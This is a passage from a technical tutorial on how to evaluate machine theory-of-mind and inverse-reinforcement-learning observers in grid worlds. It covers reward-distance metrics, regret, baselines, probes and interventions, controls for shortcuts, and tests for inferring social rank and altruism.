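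In grid worlds where the episode ends when the agent eats, adding the constant to every step can cancel the step cost. Both distances assume that episodes never end, so an experimenter has to represent the end of an episode as a state with a reward of 0 that the agent never leaves, and include that state in the comparison. Adding a constant only to the moves before the end then counts as a real difference.

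EPIC compares rewards even on impossible moves, which is useful if the rules may change later, as in the slippery grid. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this requires evaluating a learned reward on moves unlike any in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. The paper proposes another distance, DARD, which uses the rules of the world when removing shaping.

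Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one function loses little reward under the other, and a large distance means that some policy change loses a lot. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, random 32-state worlds and measured how strongly each distance correlated with the reward actually lost. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance computed with the same norm. Changing how the EPIC version measured size and distance reduced its correlation to 0.052.

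Estimating a distance from samples can also distort it. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions whose true distance was 0, although the estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order. On a small board, an experimenter can avoid this by calculating the distance exactly.

The choice of moves on which to compare reward functions can hide a serious error. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage that matched the true one except near a single distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on the moves of a randomly walking agent, but 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert moves. Agents trained on Mirage performed terribly, so the small distance was misleading. An experimenter should compare rewards on all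 plausible moves, including ones the target agent never made.

According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these distances are particularly suitable when the true rewards are available, because they don't require training a new agent. The true rewards are available in every grid-world test with programmed agents.

### Regret in a new decision

To measure use, the experimenter trains a new agent on the inferred reward and evaluates it with the true one. Regret is the reward lost:

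$$\text{regret} = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$$

*J* is the expected total of the true reward, *π\** is the best policy under that reward, and *π̂* is the best policy under the inferred one. In the opening example, ignoring the walk, regret is 0 when orange is available and 0.25 when it is missing. Skalse and colleagues recommend comparing regret with the difference between the best and worst results available. On the board without orange, that difference is also 0.25, so the helper got the worst possible result.

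Gleave and colleagues list several problems with this kind of test. Training an agent takes a lot of computation, and a failure may come from the training rather than the inferred reward. In a small grid world, value iteration mostly removes both problems because it finds the best policy exactly. But an inferred reward can also pass by luck if its mistakes concern objects that the new agent never needs to choose between. The experimenter should therefore measure regret on boards that force other choices. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports both regret in a target environment and reward error in the learning environment.

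A learned reward function can fail to train new agents well even when the agent trained alongside it performs well. Gleave and colleagues found this with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward function and an agent together so that the agent comes to imitate an expert. In a maze, two such agents scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, which scored −5.19. When new agents were trained from scratch on the two learned reward functions in the same maze, they scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable on the moves the original agents made but wrong elsewhere.

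The three kinds of measure suit different purposes. Predicting an agent's next move needs log loss. Describing what the agent values needs a ranking or a reward distance, depending on how much the behaviour can reveal. Regret matters most if another system will act on the inferred reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* orders its own measures by strength, from requiring only that the inferred reward lead to a good action to requiring that all the reward values match.

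### Baselines and a ceiling

To interpret a score, the experimenter needs to know how well a simple method and the best possible observer would do. A simplified version of the opening trial of *Machine Theory of Mind* lets us calculate both exactly. A fifth of the agents have a heavy penalty for moving and always eat the nearest object. The rest always eat their favourite, which is equally likely to be any of four colours. The observer sees an agent take one walk, then predicts which object that agent will eat on a new board, where all four objects are within reach and in new places.

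| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 1.39 |
| Nearest object | 40% | 1.33 |
| Last object eaten | 85% | 0.59 |
| Bayes-optimal observer | 85% | 0.21 |

The chance baseline gives each object the same probability. The nearest-object rule is right for all agents with the heavy cost and for a quarter of the others. An observer that hasn't seen past behaviour can't do better than this rule, because it knows only what is typical of the population. For the log loss, each rule gives its chosen object a probability equal to the rule's accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other objects.

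The Bayes-optimal observer knows the population and applies Bayes' rule to the walk, so no observer can have a lower expected loss from a single walk. In 60% of trials, the agent passed a nearer object, so it must be an ordinary agent on its way to its favourite. In the other 40%, it ate the nearest object and is equally likely to be either kind. If the colour it ate is no longer the nearest on the new board, the observer should assign a probability of 0.5 to that colour and 0.5 to the object that is now nearest. This happens in 30% of all trials and gives a loss of 0.69 each time, while the loss in the remaining trials is 0.

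The rule that predicts the last object eaten is as accurate as the ideal observer, although it ignores distance and move cost. Accuracy therefore cannot show whether an observer treated a short walk as ambiguous, but log loss can.

The choice of baseline also affects how impressive a result looks. An observer with a log loss of 0.50 closes 74% of the gap between seeing no past behaviour and the ceiling, but the last-object rule closes 66%. Experimenters should report the strongest simple rule and the observer's score on the trials where that rule fails.

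Calculating the ceiling requires the true distribution of hidden parameters and a correct model of how the agents choose. An experimenter has both when the agents follow a programmed rule. If the agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, there is usually no exact ceiling, and the best substitute is a stronger observer with more data.

### Probes and interventions

A neural observer may contain information about an agent's goal that never appears in its output. Researchers often look for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal numbers to predict a label such as the agent's favourite colour. The probe computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest sum. Researchers train the probe on some episodes and test it on others, without changing the network.

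However, information that a probe can decode may have no effect on what the network does. Suppose an observer's internal state records the last object eaten, but its predictions depend only on which object is nearest. A probe would identify most agents' favourites correctly, even though the observer doesn't use them to make predictions. Testing whether the observer uses this information requires intervening on its internal state. The experimenter changes the state so that it represents a different goal and checks whether the prediction changes to match.

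*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto targets on an 8-by-8 board. The paper tested whether the agent planned ahead, so its probes read the agent's own plans, not another agent's. The agent's memory has three layers, each of which keeps the layout of the board and stores 32 numbers for each square. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square and in which direction.

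They scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer. This keeps the most common answer, that nothing will happen on a square, from dominating the result. They also trained probes on the raw board to check whether a probe could predict the answer without the network. The probes trained on the agent's memory scored far higher.

For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and added the probe's weights to the agent's memory so that the agent would represent a plan to take the long route. They then repeated the procedure with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the percentage of interventions that made the agent solve the level by the long route.

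| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The comparison with random probes is essential. In some cases, random probes succeeded about a third of the time, so a success rate of 30% would not have been evidence that the agent used the decoded plan.

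### Cao's corridor experiment

In a blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026), Calvin Cao applied the approach of Bush and colleagues to two agents that start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and have to reach goals at the top through one of three corridors. They lose reward if they collide in a corridor. Agent A knows its own goal but not B's, which it has to infer from B's movements. Cao trained a probe on A's memory to predict which corridor B would take. The probe's macro F1 was 0.344 at the start, about chance for three corridors, and 0.903 by the fifth step.

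Cao then added the probe's weights for a different corridor to A's memory. A's immediate action probabilities shifted slightly, but its longer-term behaviour did not change. Only the weights for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector, with 1.35 times the effect. Cao's explanation is that a probe finds the direction in the memory that best predicts B's corridor, while A's policy may read the information from other directions. The result is equally consistent with A not using the information. Cao still treats the high F1 as proof that A's memory contains information about B's goal.

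That claim is modest because B may already be standing in front of its corridor by the fifth step, so a probe trained on A's raw view of the board might do just as well. Bush and colleagues made this comparison, but Cao does not report one.

Cao next looked for a more complex environment. He first considered two-player Sokoban, but on levels designed for one player, one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner. He then used Overcooked agents that other researchers had already trained. These agents compress a 5-by-5 board into 64 numbers that no longer correspond to particular squares. Cao added a probe's weights for the concept of a dish to one agent's memory, and the team's score fell by 20 points. But he could not tell which dish the agent was now representing, where it was or who was holding it. The lower score also does not show that the agent used the concept, because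 any disturbance to its memory might make it play worse.

Cao also points out that both agents in the corridor experiment run on the same neural network, so what the probe decodes might come from the shared weights and not from an inference from B's behaviour. The chance-level score at the start is some evidence against the simplest version of this worry, because A's memory evidently did not contain B's goal until B had moved. But A may be able to interpret B's movements only because B moves exactly as A would. Pairing A with a partner from a separate training run would test this. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains an agent to predict its partner's hidden states. It deliberately uses one model for both agents to make their internal representations comparable, so its results would need the same test.

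Some researchers try to design the network so that its actions depend on its beliefs. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) train part of an agent's network to output explicit beliefs, such as which landmark is the target. The agent chooses its actions from these beliefs and a second set of numbers for any other information it needs. Training penalizes any overlap in information between the two, because the agent could otherwise ignore the beliefs and get the same information from the second set. An intervention is still necessary to show that a belief affects an action, but this design leaves the network fewer ways to choose actions without using the beliefs.

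### The ToMnet-N critique

*Evaluating Machine Theory of Mind* (Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin, in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues) examines whether networks like ToMnet infer mental states at all. It introduces ToMnet-N, an open-source version with changes meant to make shortcuts harder. ToMnet-N predicts one action at a time instead of several outcomes at once, and leaves out the mental state net. Its maps come from Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that assembles varied layouts from small pieces that fit together.

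Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin repeated the core ToMnet experiments, including a false-belief test based on the Sally-Anne task, and report that ToMnet-N predicted the agents' paths accurately. They argue that this accuracy doesn't show that the network represented the agents' beliefs, because about 10% of the training data consisted of false-belief scenarios and the network could have learned what agents typically do in them. They conclude that ToMnet-N succeeds mainly through pattern recognition, and that real machine theory of mind may need a different kind of architecture.

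This explanation is plausible, but their short paper does not establish it. They report no scores and no control experiment, such as training the same network without the false-belief scenarios. The original ToMnet showed the expected pattern even when no objects had moved in training, though it may not have needed any notion of belief to do so. It is also unclear what evidence would distinguish inference from pattern recognition, unless the two lead to different predictions in some test.

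*Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related criticism. ToMnet is given the whole grid and always answers the same type of question, what the agent will do next, so its training determines what it pays attention to. An experimenter could address this by testing a trained observer on a question it wasn't trained to answer, such as which object to bring the agent.

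### A checklist of controls

Each control below tests for one shortcut. If an observer still scores well, that shortcut cannot explain its success.

| Shortcut | Control |
|---|---|
| Predicting the nearest object | Score separately the boards where the agent's favourite is not the nearest |
| Predicting whatever the agent ate last | Include past walks where the favourite was out of reach, and compare log loss with this rule |
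| Predicting a place on the board | Move the objects between the past walks and the test |
| Predicting the most popular colour | Make every colour the favourite equally often |
| Relying on habits that all agents share | Compare with an observer that sees no past behaviour |
| Ignoring which agent it is watching | Give the observer another agent's past, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did by shuffling embeddings, and check that predictions get worse |
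| Getting the favourite right and the other objects wrong | Remove the favourite, then measure the ranking and the regret |
| Memorizing responses to false-belief scenes | Leave those scenes out of training |
| A probe that works out the answer itself | Train the same probe on the raw board and on an untrained network |
| A decoded goal that the network does not use | Change the goal in the network's internal state and check that predictions change to match |
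| An intervention that works by disturbing the network | Add a random vector of the same size |
| Understanding only copies of itself | Test with agents from separate training runs |

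## Test for social rank

Social rank determines which agent gets a contested object, so it affects an agent's behaviour only when another agent is present. An agent crossing a board alone shows which objects it likes and how much it minds walking, but not its rank.

A simple model gives each agent a number *r* for its rank, with higher numbers for more dominant agents. When agents *i* and *j* compete for the same object, *i* gets it with probability

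$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_i - r_j))}$$

Two agents of equal rank each win half of their contests against each other. If their ranks differ by 1.1, the higher-ranked agent wins 75% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it wins 95%. Adding the same number to every rank changes none of these probabilities, so an experimenter can score an observer only on the order of the agents or on the differences between their ranks.

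### Estimating rank from contests

Researchers who study animals estimate rank by recording who yields to whom over food, mates and other resources. In the usual definition, given in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024), one animal is dominant over another if it is very likely to escalate a conflict and win most of the resources, while the other yields. The hierarchy is the set of these relationships for every pair. In one study the paper cites, researchers recorded aggressive behaviour in 14 groups of four hens for two days.

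The contest model uses such a record to estimate the difference in rank. If A wins 15 of 20 contests against B, the best estimate is ln(15/5), or about 1.1. With only 20 contests, this record is compatible with A winning anywhere from about 52% to 89% of contests in the long run. If A wins all 20, the record shows who is dominant but sets no upper limit on the difference.

Rachum and colleagues applied the animal definitions to artificial agents. They trained 300 populations of six agents on Chicken, a game in which each player in a pair either insists or yields. If one insists and the other yields, the one that insists gains 5 and the other loses 2. If both insist, both lose 10. If both yield, neither gains anything. Each agent could see only which opponent it was facing. The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of insisting when the two met was more than 55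 percentage points higher.

The agents developed hierarchies without being told to. Once an agent has learned that a particular opponent will insist, it loses 2 by yielding and 10 by insisting, so it yields, even though the prize is worth the same to both. The top-ranked agent varied between populations.

The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. In 17 of these, some agents formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The other 231 ranked all six agents from top to bottom. Six agents can form 32,768 hierarchies, only 720 of them without cycles, so the agents evidently didn't settle each pair's relationship independently. The contest model cannot represent a cycle because it gives each agent a single number. An experimenter should check for cycles before scoring an observer on one overall ranking.

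Rachum and colleagues calculated the hierarchies from a complete record of who insisted. No observer had to infer them.

### Why B leaves the red object

Suppose agents A and B are on a board with a red object, and B leaves it to A. B may not want red objects, or it may want this one but rank below A and expect to lose. B may also have a positive altruism level, which means it values A's reward.

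The first two explanations can produce the same choices. Suppose B can compete with A for red or take a blue object that nobody else wants. Ignoring walking distance, competing is worth B's reward for red multiplied by its chance of winning. If red is worth 0.8 to B and B ranks 1.1 below A, its chance of winning is 0.25, so competing is worth 0.2. Competing is also worth 0.2 if red is worth 0.4 and the two have equal rank, which gives B a 0.5 chance. If both versions of B value blue at 0.3, both take blue. An observer cannot tell the two explanations apart from any number of boards with the same two rivals and a contested red object, unless it also sees who wins when the rivals compete. Such contests may be rare, since a subordinate that expects to lose avoids them.

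Further trials can distinguish between the explanations by changing who else is present. In the barrier trial below, A cannot reach red while B is choosing, but A receives red afterwards if B leaves it.

| Trial | B does not want red | B ranks below A | B is generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both free | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| B alone | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |
| B with a weaker partner | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |
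| A behind a barrier | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |

The barrier trial works only if A receives the leftovers. If A could never get red, a generous B would have no reason to leave red, and the result would be the same as when B is alone. In the trial with a weaker partner, B may be generous to A but not to the weaker agent. The barrier trial avoids this problem by keeping A as the partner.

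Suppose the observer starts by considering the three explanations equally likely, and B follows the table 90% of the time. Each explanation stays at one third however often the observer sees B leave red to A. If B then takes red when alone, the probability that it doesn't want red falls to 0.05, and the other two explanations rise to 0.47 each. If B also takes red when A is behind the barrier, the probability of low rank rises to 0.89. If B takes red from a weaker partner too, that probability reaches 0.99.

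B may be somewhat generous and also rank slightly below A. To estimate both, the experimenter has to vary the value of the blue object and the strength of the partner, using a crossed design like the one that separates preference from move cost.

For rank to matter, the dominant agent must also know the object is there, so B can safely take a red object that A has never seen. Psychologists used this fact in a well-known experiment with chimpanzees.

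### Competitive feeding with chimpanzees

In competitive feeding, two chimpanzees wait in cages on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter places food between them. One is dominant and almost always gets any food that both can reach. The experimenter controls what the dominant animal sees by putting food behind an obstacle or closing that animal's door, and tests whether the subordinate goes for food that the dominant animal doesn't know about.

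*Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that Hare, Call and Tomasello published in 2001. The subordinate chimpanzee got a head start, because the dominant one's door stayed closed until the subordinate touched the floor of the central room or thirty seconds had passed. In occasional extra trials, the experimenters put food in the open and released both animals at once, so that the subordinate would not become confident of always reaching the food first.

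The study had three parts, with eight or nine chimpanzees in each. The first tested whether a subordinate can tell if the dominant animal saw the food being hidden or moved. In the second, only one of two dominant animals had watched the food being hidden, and one of the two was then released. The third used two pieces of food, and the dominant animal always saw the first being hidden but only sometimes saw what happened to the second.

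Subordinate chimpanzees in the original experiments got more food when the dominant animal couldn't see one of the pieces. The 2001 results suggest that chimpanzees can distinguish a rival that knows where a single piece of food is from one that never saw it or has a false belief about it. They couldn't make this distinction when there were two pieces and the rival knew about only one.

The psychologists Penn and Povinelli objected in 2007 that a subordinate might succeed with a simple learned rule, such as avoiding food that the dominant animal's eyes have pointed at. In the test they proposed, the subject first learns to collect food alone, then learns to leave the larger portion to a dominant competitor. Finally, it faces at least eight scenarios that differ in what the competitor has seen, so no single simple rule should work in all of them.

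The experimenters chose pairs of animals whose rank was already established and who knew which of them was dominant. The test therefore measures whether the subordinate can infer what the dominant animal has seen, not whether an observer can work out which animal is dominant.

### Grid-world versions

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) describes an early grid-world version. A subordinate agent learned by reinforcement learning whether to approach a single piece of food. The dominant agent didn't move or learn. The subordinate received a reward of −1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent could see, +1,000 for eating food outside the dominant agent's view, and −0.1 for each step. It had to combine the dominant agent's position, the direction it faced and the position of the food, and it learned to pass simple tests of this kind.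 Labash and colleagues built rank into the reward, so the subordinate only had to work out what the other agent could see.

In 2021, Michelson and colleagues planned a grid-world version of the 2001 experiment, including its head start and extra trials, and of the test by Penn and Povinelli. They then built an environment called Standoff, which Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, describe in detail. The subject and a programmed competitor start on opposite sides of a room with a row of boxes between them. In one scenario, the events run as follows:

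1. Both agents watch as a small treat appears and a box covers it.
2. An opaque block cuts off the competitor's view.
3. A larger treat appears, and a box covers it as well.
4. Both agents enter a curtained area, where neither can see which way the other goes.
5. The competitor heads for the small treat, the only one it knows about, so the subject should take the large one.

Without the curtains, the subject could watch where the competitor was going and would not need to infer the competitor's beliefs. The environment has several adjustable settings.

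| Setting | What the experimenter can change |
|---|---|
| Priority | Which agent is closer to the treats and so wins a contest |
| Effect of the competitor's choice | Whether its chosen treat disappears or stays and becomes more valuable to the subject |
| Visibility of decisions | Whether one agent can watch the other choose |
| Number of competitors | Whether the subject must remember which of them saw each event |
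| Source of ignorance | Whether a door blocks the competitor's view or it faces away |
| Preferences | Whether the competitor prefers large treats, small treats or empty boxes |
| Complexity | The number of places and events to remember, and the delay before release |

The priority setting comes closest to a test of rank, but Standoff places the treats closer to the agent with priority, so the subject can still see rank. To make rank a hidden parameter, an experimenter would have to keep the distances equal, give one agent priority by a rule the subject cannot see, and let the subject watch earlier contests.

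Standoff was hard for ordinary learning methods. Michelson (2023), in *Theory of Mind*, reported that standard reinforcement learning succeeded at a preliminary navigation task, but no agent performed consistently on the theory-of-mind tasks.

### The 2024 Standoff study

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler problem. The room was eight squares by eight, with five boxes and two treats of different sizes. A neural network saw a sequence of five views of the room and had to name the box that the subject should choose, without having to move around.

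The correct answer was the best treat that the opponent was not about to take. With no opponent, this was always the larger treat. If the opponent knew where the larger treat was, the answer was the smaller one. Other cases needed more careful reasoning. Suppose the large treat goes into a box while the opponent can't see, and the small treat then goes into another box in full view. The treats swap places while the opponent's view is blocked again. The opponent then heads for the box where it saw the small treat go, but that box now contains the large one. The subject should therefore choose the small treat, even though the opponent doesn't know the large one exists.

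Michelson and colleagues generated 296 sequences of events by varying the order of placements and swaps and what the opponent saw of them. They then varied the timings and box positions to produce 47,040 trials. They sorted the trials by whether the opponent had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, and by whether the opponent was present, which gave 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 groups. When the opponent was absent, they sorted the trials by what it would have believed had it been there.

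They trained the same kind of network, which had no special components for theory of mind, on different subsets:

- all trials with the opponent absent, all trials with it present, or both;
- just one of the 18 groups;
- all trials with the opponent absent, plus one of the nine groups with it present;
- the groups in which the opponent had the same kind of belief about both treats, with it present and absent.

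For each subset, they trained three networks and averaged the results. Accuracy on the groups included in training was at least 97% for every subset. On new groups, the networks did well when the correct choice was usually the same as in training, and badly when it was not.

The subset closest to the first two stages of Penn and Povinelli's test combined all trials without an opponent and the trials where the opponent knew where both treats were. Networks trained on it did poorly whenever the opponent lacked a belief or had a false one. This is unsurprising, because the correct choice in that training set was always the larger treat when there was no opponent and the smaller treat when there was one. A network could get every answer right by checking only whether an opponent was there, without using what the opponent had seen. A subject that already understood the connection between seeing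 and knowing could have passed, and competitive feeding assumes that animals already have this knowledge.

One group was particularly hard for networks trained on other groups. The opponent had no belief about the larger treat and a false belief about the smaller one. The opponent therefore went to the wrong box for the smaller treat, and in 34.5% of trials that box happened to contain the larger one, compared with 20% or less in every other group. A network that always chose the larger treat when the opponent didn't know about it would be wrong in about a third of this group's trials.

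Michelson and colleagues conclude that the networks tended to learn shallow patterns and didn't make accurate inferences about beliefs. But most networks trained on a single group without an opponent also did badly on other groups without one, which suggests that beliefs were only part of the difficulty. The correct answer in all of these trials is the larger treat, so the networks must have had trouble tracking it through unfamiliar sequences of placements and swaps. Experimenters should measure this ability separately before they attribute a failure to a lack of theory of mind.

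The researchers also checked whether the networks had the same pattern of difficulty as chimpanzees had with two pieces of food. They expected networks trained on opponents with different kinds of belief about the two treats to transfer better to opponents with the same kind of belief about both than the reverse. With an opponent present, accuracy was instead 10.2% higher on average for networks trained on the same kind of belief and tested on different kinds, but accuracy varied so widely between pairs of groups that the average means little.

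Rank never varies in this study. The opponent is closer to the boxes and wins every contest, and the correct answers already reflect this. The network has to work out which treat a dominant opponent will take, so high accuracy doesn't show whether it could tell a dominant agent from a subordinate one.

### ToMnet+ and personal preferences

ToMnet+ infers a different kind of social order, how much an agent values each of several people. Each of 30 simulated agents had four social targets, which stood for people who offered it support, and each target had a reward between 0 and 26. An agent moved on 12-by-12 boards with up to 50 barriers and one to four targets, and chose a target based on its reward and distance. Given one complete walk and the start of another, the network predicted which target the agent would approach.

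The developers also collected data from twelve people. Each named four close friends or relatives and rated them on seven statements from a psychological questionnaire about social support, such as whether they could count on that person when they needed help. Each friend or relative's average rating, multiplied by 23/9, became the reward for reaching them in the game. Participants then moved a marker to one of the people on the board and received that reward minus one point per step. Two participants played twice with different people, which made 14 sets of data.

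ToMnet+ predicted the simulated agents' choices with over 80% accuracy and the human players' choices with 50.0% to 81.6% accuracy. The developers compared these figures with a chance level of 100% divided by the average number of targets on a board. If boards with one, two, three and four targets were equally common, this would give 40%, but a random guess among the targets present would be right 52% of the time, because it can't be wrong when there is only one. The lowest accuracy for human players may therefore be no better than guessing. Always predicting the nearest target would probably do much better than chance, especially for the six simulated agents whose four rewards were almost equal.

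The developers placed all four targets at equal distances from the agent, on boards without barriers, so that distance could not explain the ranking. They averaged the network's predictions over 100 such trials and ranked the targets by probability. The inferred rankings correlated significantly with the true ones for both simulated agents and people, and the test statistic for people implies a positive correlation in all 14 sets.

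However, the developers trained a separate network for each agent or person. A network trained on only one agent can store that agent's preferences in its weights and make predictions without using the walk it receives as evidence. The results show that preferences can be recovered from a network trained on one agent's choices, but not that ToMnet+ can infer the preferences of someone new. The human players also saw each person's reward on the screen, so, as the developers acknowledge, they may have been maximizing points rather than acting on how they felt about the people.

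B's order of preference among other agents determines whom B approaches, and it can differ completely from A's. A dominance order instead applies to the whole group and determines who gets an object that two agents both want. B might value A's company more than anyone's and still rank above, below or level with A. The targets in ToMnet+ never moved or competed, so the agents' choices contain no information about dominance.

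### Inferring hierarchy from behaviour

Little published work models an observer who infers rank itself. *Theory of Minds* (2019) uses Bayes' rule to infer the stances that agents take towards one another, but the hierarchy in its model consists of levels of planning, not social ranks. The closest recent work, *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), models how people judge from what two people do together whether their relationship is formal or intimate.

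Their model extends the inverted planner with a social cost. The total cost of an action is the physical effort plus the discomfort it causes, given by

$$\text{discomfort} = \text{risk} \times (1 - I)^{\gamma}$$

where *I* is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other. With γ at 1, biting from the same burrito at a risk of 0.8 has a cost of 0.64 for two people with an intimacy of 0.2, and 0.08 for two with an intimacy of 0.9. Seeing them share a burrito is therefore evidence of intimacy, but weaker evidence if the food truck had only one left. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured people's judgements about desires, physical surroundings and relationships.

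Chen and colleagues leave other dimensions of relationships to future work. The same kind of model could include rank as an extra penalty for taking an object that a higher-ranking agent wants. When B leaves the red object, the observer would then weigh the possibility that B has low rank against the possibility that B doesn't want it, just as it weighs intimacy against a shortage of burritos.

A grid-world test of this ability could use programmed agents that follow the contest model. The observer would watch some pairs compete and then predict the outcome for a pair it had never seen compete. The experimenter should choose the pairs so that counting wins gives the wrong answer. Suppose A wins only 25% of its contests, all against a very strong agent, while C wins 75%, all against a very weak one. The strong agent beats the weak one 99% of the time, which puts them about 4.6 apart in rank.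 A is 1.1 below the strong agent and C is 1.1 above the weak one, so A ranks about 2.4 above C and should win about 92% of their contests, whereas an observer that only counted wins would choose C.

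## Test for willingness to cooperate

An agent that passes up one object for another that suits its partner may be altruistic, or it may just prefer the second object. To find out how far an agent will cooperate, an observer has to separate the agent's own rewards from its altruism level. Villin and Dimitrakakis define the altruism level, λ, by its effect on the reward that the agent tries to maximize:

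$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s own reward, *n* is the number of agents, and the sum covers everyone except *i*. The effective reward *R<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's own reward plus λ times the average of the others' own rewards. An agent with λ at 0 is selfish. With λ at 1, it cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own. With λ at −1, it would give up one unit of its own reward to lower that average by one unit. The scale comes from a 1966 paper by Jack Sawyer on cooperative and competitive attitudes.

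The formula covers pure conflict and pure teamwork as special cases. If every agent has a level of −1, their effective rewards always add up to zero, as in chess. If every agent has a level of *n* − 1 (1 for a pair), they all have the same effective reward and act as a team.

### Altruism or taste

Suppose A shares a board with B and must choose between objects X and Y. X gives A a reward of 1 and B nothing, while Y gives A 0.6 and B 1. If A's altruism level is λ, Y is worth 0.6 + λ to A, so A chooses Y when λ is above 0.4. But a selfish agent that gets 1.1 from Y also chooses Y, and an observer could not tell the two agents apart by watching them repeat the choice with B.

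A new partner, C, with the opposite tastes does reveal which agent is altruistic. C gets 1 from X and nothing from Y. X is now worth 1 + λ to the altruist and Y only 0.6, so the altruist switches to X, while the selfish agent still takes Y.

If A follows the Boltzmann formula, the observer can also work out the size of λ. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 5. With B, Y is worth 0.2 more than X to A, so A chooses Y 73% of the time, and the log odds are 1. With C, Y is worth 1.0 less than X, so A chooses Y 0.7% of the time, and the log odds are −5. A's own taste shifts both log odds equally, while its altruism raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Half their sum is −2, and dividing by β gives A's own preference for Y, −0.4. Half their difference is 3, and dividing by β gives λ, 0.6.

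To detect a negative altruism level, the experimenter has to make A give up some of its own reward to harm B. Suppose one object gives both agents 1, and another gives A 0.8 and B nothing. A would choose the second object only if its altruism level were below −0.2 or it liked that object more than the observer thinks. The same change of partner can rule out the second explanation.

### Why two groups can be enough

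In the example, the observer already knows what B and C like. Usually it has to infer everyone's rewards at once. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that an observer that watches only one group can determine each agent's own rewards only up to potential-based shaping, as with a single agent, even if it knows all the altruism levels.

They resolve this by changing an agent's partners. Partners help determine what happens after each of the agent's moves, so to the agent they are part of the environment. New partners therefore act like new rules for how the board changes, which can expose shaping.

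The main theorem assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent follows the Boltzmann formula given how the others behave. It also assumes that the observer knows β and has seen enough to know every agent's policy in two different groups. Under these assumptions, the observer can determine every altruism level exactly, and every agent's own rewards up to a constant, if and only if each agent's two groups satisfy a rank condition.

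The rank condition requires the two groups to create sufficiently different dynamics. As with a single agent in two environments, it fails if shaping can produce the same altered rewards in both groups, other than by adding a constant. In a game with 512 states, for example, each group has 512 potentials, and the equations that match the altered rewards must determine all but one of the 1,024 potentials. If the partners in both groups behave alike, the second group adds no new equations, so the condition fails.

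The same reasoning explains why altruism becomes identifiable. Suppose an observer overestimates A's altruism level by 0.1. It could still explain A's behaviour with B by lowering its estimate of A's own reward wherever B gains. But C gains in different places, so the lowered estimate would give wrong predictions of A's behaviour with C. An agent's altruism would still be impossible to identify if its partners were indifferent to everything, because their rewards would add the same amount to every option.

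Adding one agent provides enough groups to observe. In a two-player game, three agents can form the pairs A and B, B and C, and A and C, so each agent is seen with two partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check when agents make mistakes or β is unknown. In practice, they recommend observing several groups and using Bayesian inference.

### Two Bayesian methods

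Their direct reward posterior is a multi-agent version of inverting a planner. For each candidate set of rewards and altruism levels for all the agents, the method calculates the implied equilibrium, averaging over plausible values of β. This takes a lot of computation, and the method assumes that the agents play an equilibrium.

The policy-oriented reward posterior avoids that assumption. It begins by inferring what the agents tend to do in each state, without any account of why. It then draws a number of plausible policies and weights each candidate set of rewards by how close to optimal those policies would be under it:

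$$P(R \mid \pi) \propto P(R)\, e^{-c\,\Delta_R(\pi)}$$

Δ is the gap between the policies π and optimal behaviour under rewards *R*, and *c* controls how strongly that gap counts against a candidate. Villin and Dimitrakakis try two measures of the gap. One, the imitation gap, is the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. Calculating it requires finding each agent's best response to the others.

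The policy stability gap is cheaper. The method values each action on the assumption that everyone keeps to the inferred policies. It puts these values into the Boltzmann formula and compares the resulting probabilities, σ, with the agent's policy:

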